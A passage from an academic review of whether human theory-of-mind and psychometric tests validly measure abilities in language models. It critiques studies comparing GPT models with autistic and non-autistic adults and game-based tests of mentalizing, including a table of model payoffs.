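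Millière and Rathkopf go further, calling it mechanistic chauvinism to assume that a model's method cannot be general because it differs from the human one. A system that uses an unfamiliar algorithm can still add if the algorithm works on new numbers, but one that has only memorised a list of sums cannot. They would judge a method by how widely it works, which is close to Bennett's proposal to test an animal on many different cases. By that standard, the weakness of the lookback mechanism in Llama-3-70B is its narrow range rather than the fact that it is mechanical.

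Treating every failure as a missing ability has been called auxiliary oversight, and some reports on the reversed profile can fairly be criticized for it. Taken too far, though, this criticism would let a model's defenders blame every failure on some factor other than the ability being tested. Such an explanation has to be tested by removing the suspected obstacle and checking whether scores recover. They did recover in Ackerman's game when recent models could reason before judging their own ignorance, but only slightly in the Director Task when text replaced the images.

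Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, proposes defining an ability by its place in a network of other abilities and tests. He contrasts this with a causal and an inferential account. On the causal account, an ability must exist inside the system and cause its scores. He thinks this is hard to defend for language models because research on their internal workings has mostly explained narrow behaviours. The inferential account concerns whether the evidence justifies a particular use of the scores, so it does little to define the ability.

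For theory of mind, the human network would include the expectations that Level 1 judgements are easier than Level 2, that understanding how seeing leads to knowing comes before understanding false belief, and that different forms of belief test give consistent results. Freiesleben recommends starting from the human network because people will take a phrase like "theory of mind" in its human sense, but he allows that the network for models may turn out to be different.

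Given that concession, the reversed profile could mean either that the visual tests are faulty or that seeing and believing are related differently in models than in children. The network approach sets no limit on how much can change before the ability should be called something else. Freiesleben also argues that rich networks are easier to build for models than for people, since researchers can give one model any number of tests. They can, but each correlation in the network has to be estimated across independent models, and there are few of them.

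Sühr and colleagues reject giving human tests to models altogether. A test calibrated on people may not work the same way on models, and the trait itself, shaped by human bodies and social life, may not exist in a model. They compare the practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, which may display a number although the arm has no pulse. After trying human tests of sexism, racism and morality on 17 models, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) also conclude in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* that such tests need to be adapted first.

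The objection to using the human pattern to interpret a model's scores is strong against personality profiles and claims that a model has the theory of mind of a six-year-old, but weaker against tests with matched controls. For example, GPT-5.2-chat's success in distinguishing a teammate's true beliefs from false ones is informative about the model without any comparison with a child.

### Models beside autistic and non-autistic people

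*Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?* (2024) directly compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 51 autistic adults and groups of 54 non-autistic adults on two Italian tests. One test has 13 stories about things like white lies, irony and double bluff. The other has 58 stories, and the respondent names the character's emotion in each. Neither test measures visual perspective-taking, and neither is a standard false-belief test, so the study could not have found the dissociation seen in autistic children.

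GPT-4 got all 13 stories right, significantly better than the autistic group. GPT-3.5 got 11 right, which did not differ significantly from either human group. With so few stories, a score of 11 is compatible with a true success rate from 55% to 98%, so a significant difference was unlikely. On the emotion stories, GPT-3.5 scored 53%, significantly below the non-autistic adults but not significantly below the autistic ones. GPT-4 scored 66% and did not differ significantly from either group.

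If a model's score does not differ significantly from the autistic group's, that does not show the model is similar to the group. The researchers treated each model as a single case but compared its score with the average of each group, which ignores how much people within a group differ. Whether a score is typical of a group depends on where it falls among the members' scores. The groups were also poorly matched on sex. Of the adults who took the first test, 39 of the 54 non-autistic participants were women, compared with 11 of the 51 autistic participants.

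GPT-3.5's two errors, on persuasion and double bluff, were on the two stories the autistic group found hardest. Two errors placed at random would fall on exactly those stories once in 78 times. The match is suggestive, but it would also be expected if these stories were the hardest for everyone.

The researchers also found both models verbose and repetitive, and thought this resembled the style of autistic adults without intellectual disability. Style is a poor basis for this comparison because training or a user's instructions can change it. Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, also got rambling answers in pilot tests and rewrote their prompts to reduce them. With the new prompts, GPT-4 came close to human accuracy on a faux pas test and did better than people with autistic traits, although up to 42% of its answers contained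 expressions of uncertainty such as "maybe".

Their summary of earlier research shows how unstable such resemblances are. In one study, GPT-4 scored about 67% on a test of understanding hints, close to the 69% or so that a group of people with schizophrenia had scored. Strachan and colleagues, who compared models with 1,907 people in all according to *IEEE Spectrum*, found that GPT-4 scored close to 100% on the same kind of test. Judged by its total score, GPT-4 would resemble a clinical group in one study and outperform a general sample in the other.

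In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used games instead of stories to compare 251 people from a general sample with 2,099 model "agents". In one game, the participant played an employee who chose each round whether to work or shirk, while the employer, a program that adapted to the participant's choices, chose whether to inspect. In one condition, the model first had to predict the employer's choice, and the best reply to that prediction became its move.

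| Model | Average payoff, ordinary prompt | Average payoff, predicting first | Accuracy of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No different from chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | Not tested |

GPT-5 did about as well as people, as did GPT-4.1 when it predicted first, and the others did worse. Sohail and colleagues conclude that models show signs of mentalizing (inferring others' beliefs and intentions to guide one's own choices) and that predicting first improves it. The last column gives reason to doubt that improvement for two of the models. Gemini's predictions were worse than a coin toss, yet its payoff rose by more than half when it predicted first. Across the eight groups, including the human one, those that changed their choice more often from round to round tended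 to earn more (*r* = 0.74). Predicting first may therefore have helped partly by making the models repeat their choices less, since an adaptive opponent can exploit repetition.

Sohail and colleagues fitted mathematical models of decision-making to the sequence of choices, which is more informative than comparing totals. People's choices in this game best fitted a model of a player who anticipates how their own moves will influence the opponent. In a version of rock, paper, scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning and outperformed people. This evidence comes closer to Hu and colleagues' *f* than a test score does, although two different procedures can still produce the same choices.

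The 2,099 agents are repeated runs of four models under one or two prompts, so they measure precisely how those models play but provide very little evidence about models in general. The conditions also differed, since people had four seconds to choose in the employee game and believed they were playing against another person, while GPT-5 could reason at length before each move.

This evidence does not justify calling a model's profile autistic-like. The models that did better on perception than on belief did so mostly on tests where the text stated who perceived what, and many later tests found the opposite order. The human pattern is no better established, since many autistic people pass belief tests and the evidence on Level 2 perspective-taking is disputed. Autism is also a developmental condition that clinicians diagnose from a person's history and behaviour, so a set of test scores would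 not establish it even in a person.

It could still be useful to test whether a model fails false-belief items while passing photograph items with the same wording, whether it does so in both text and images, and whether it gets the same items wrong as autistic children after adjusting for how hard the items are for everyone. A model that met all three conditions would share one dissociation with some autistic children, and describing that dissociation would be more accurate than applying the term "autism" to the model.
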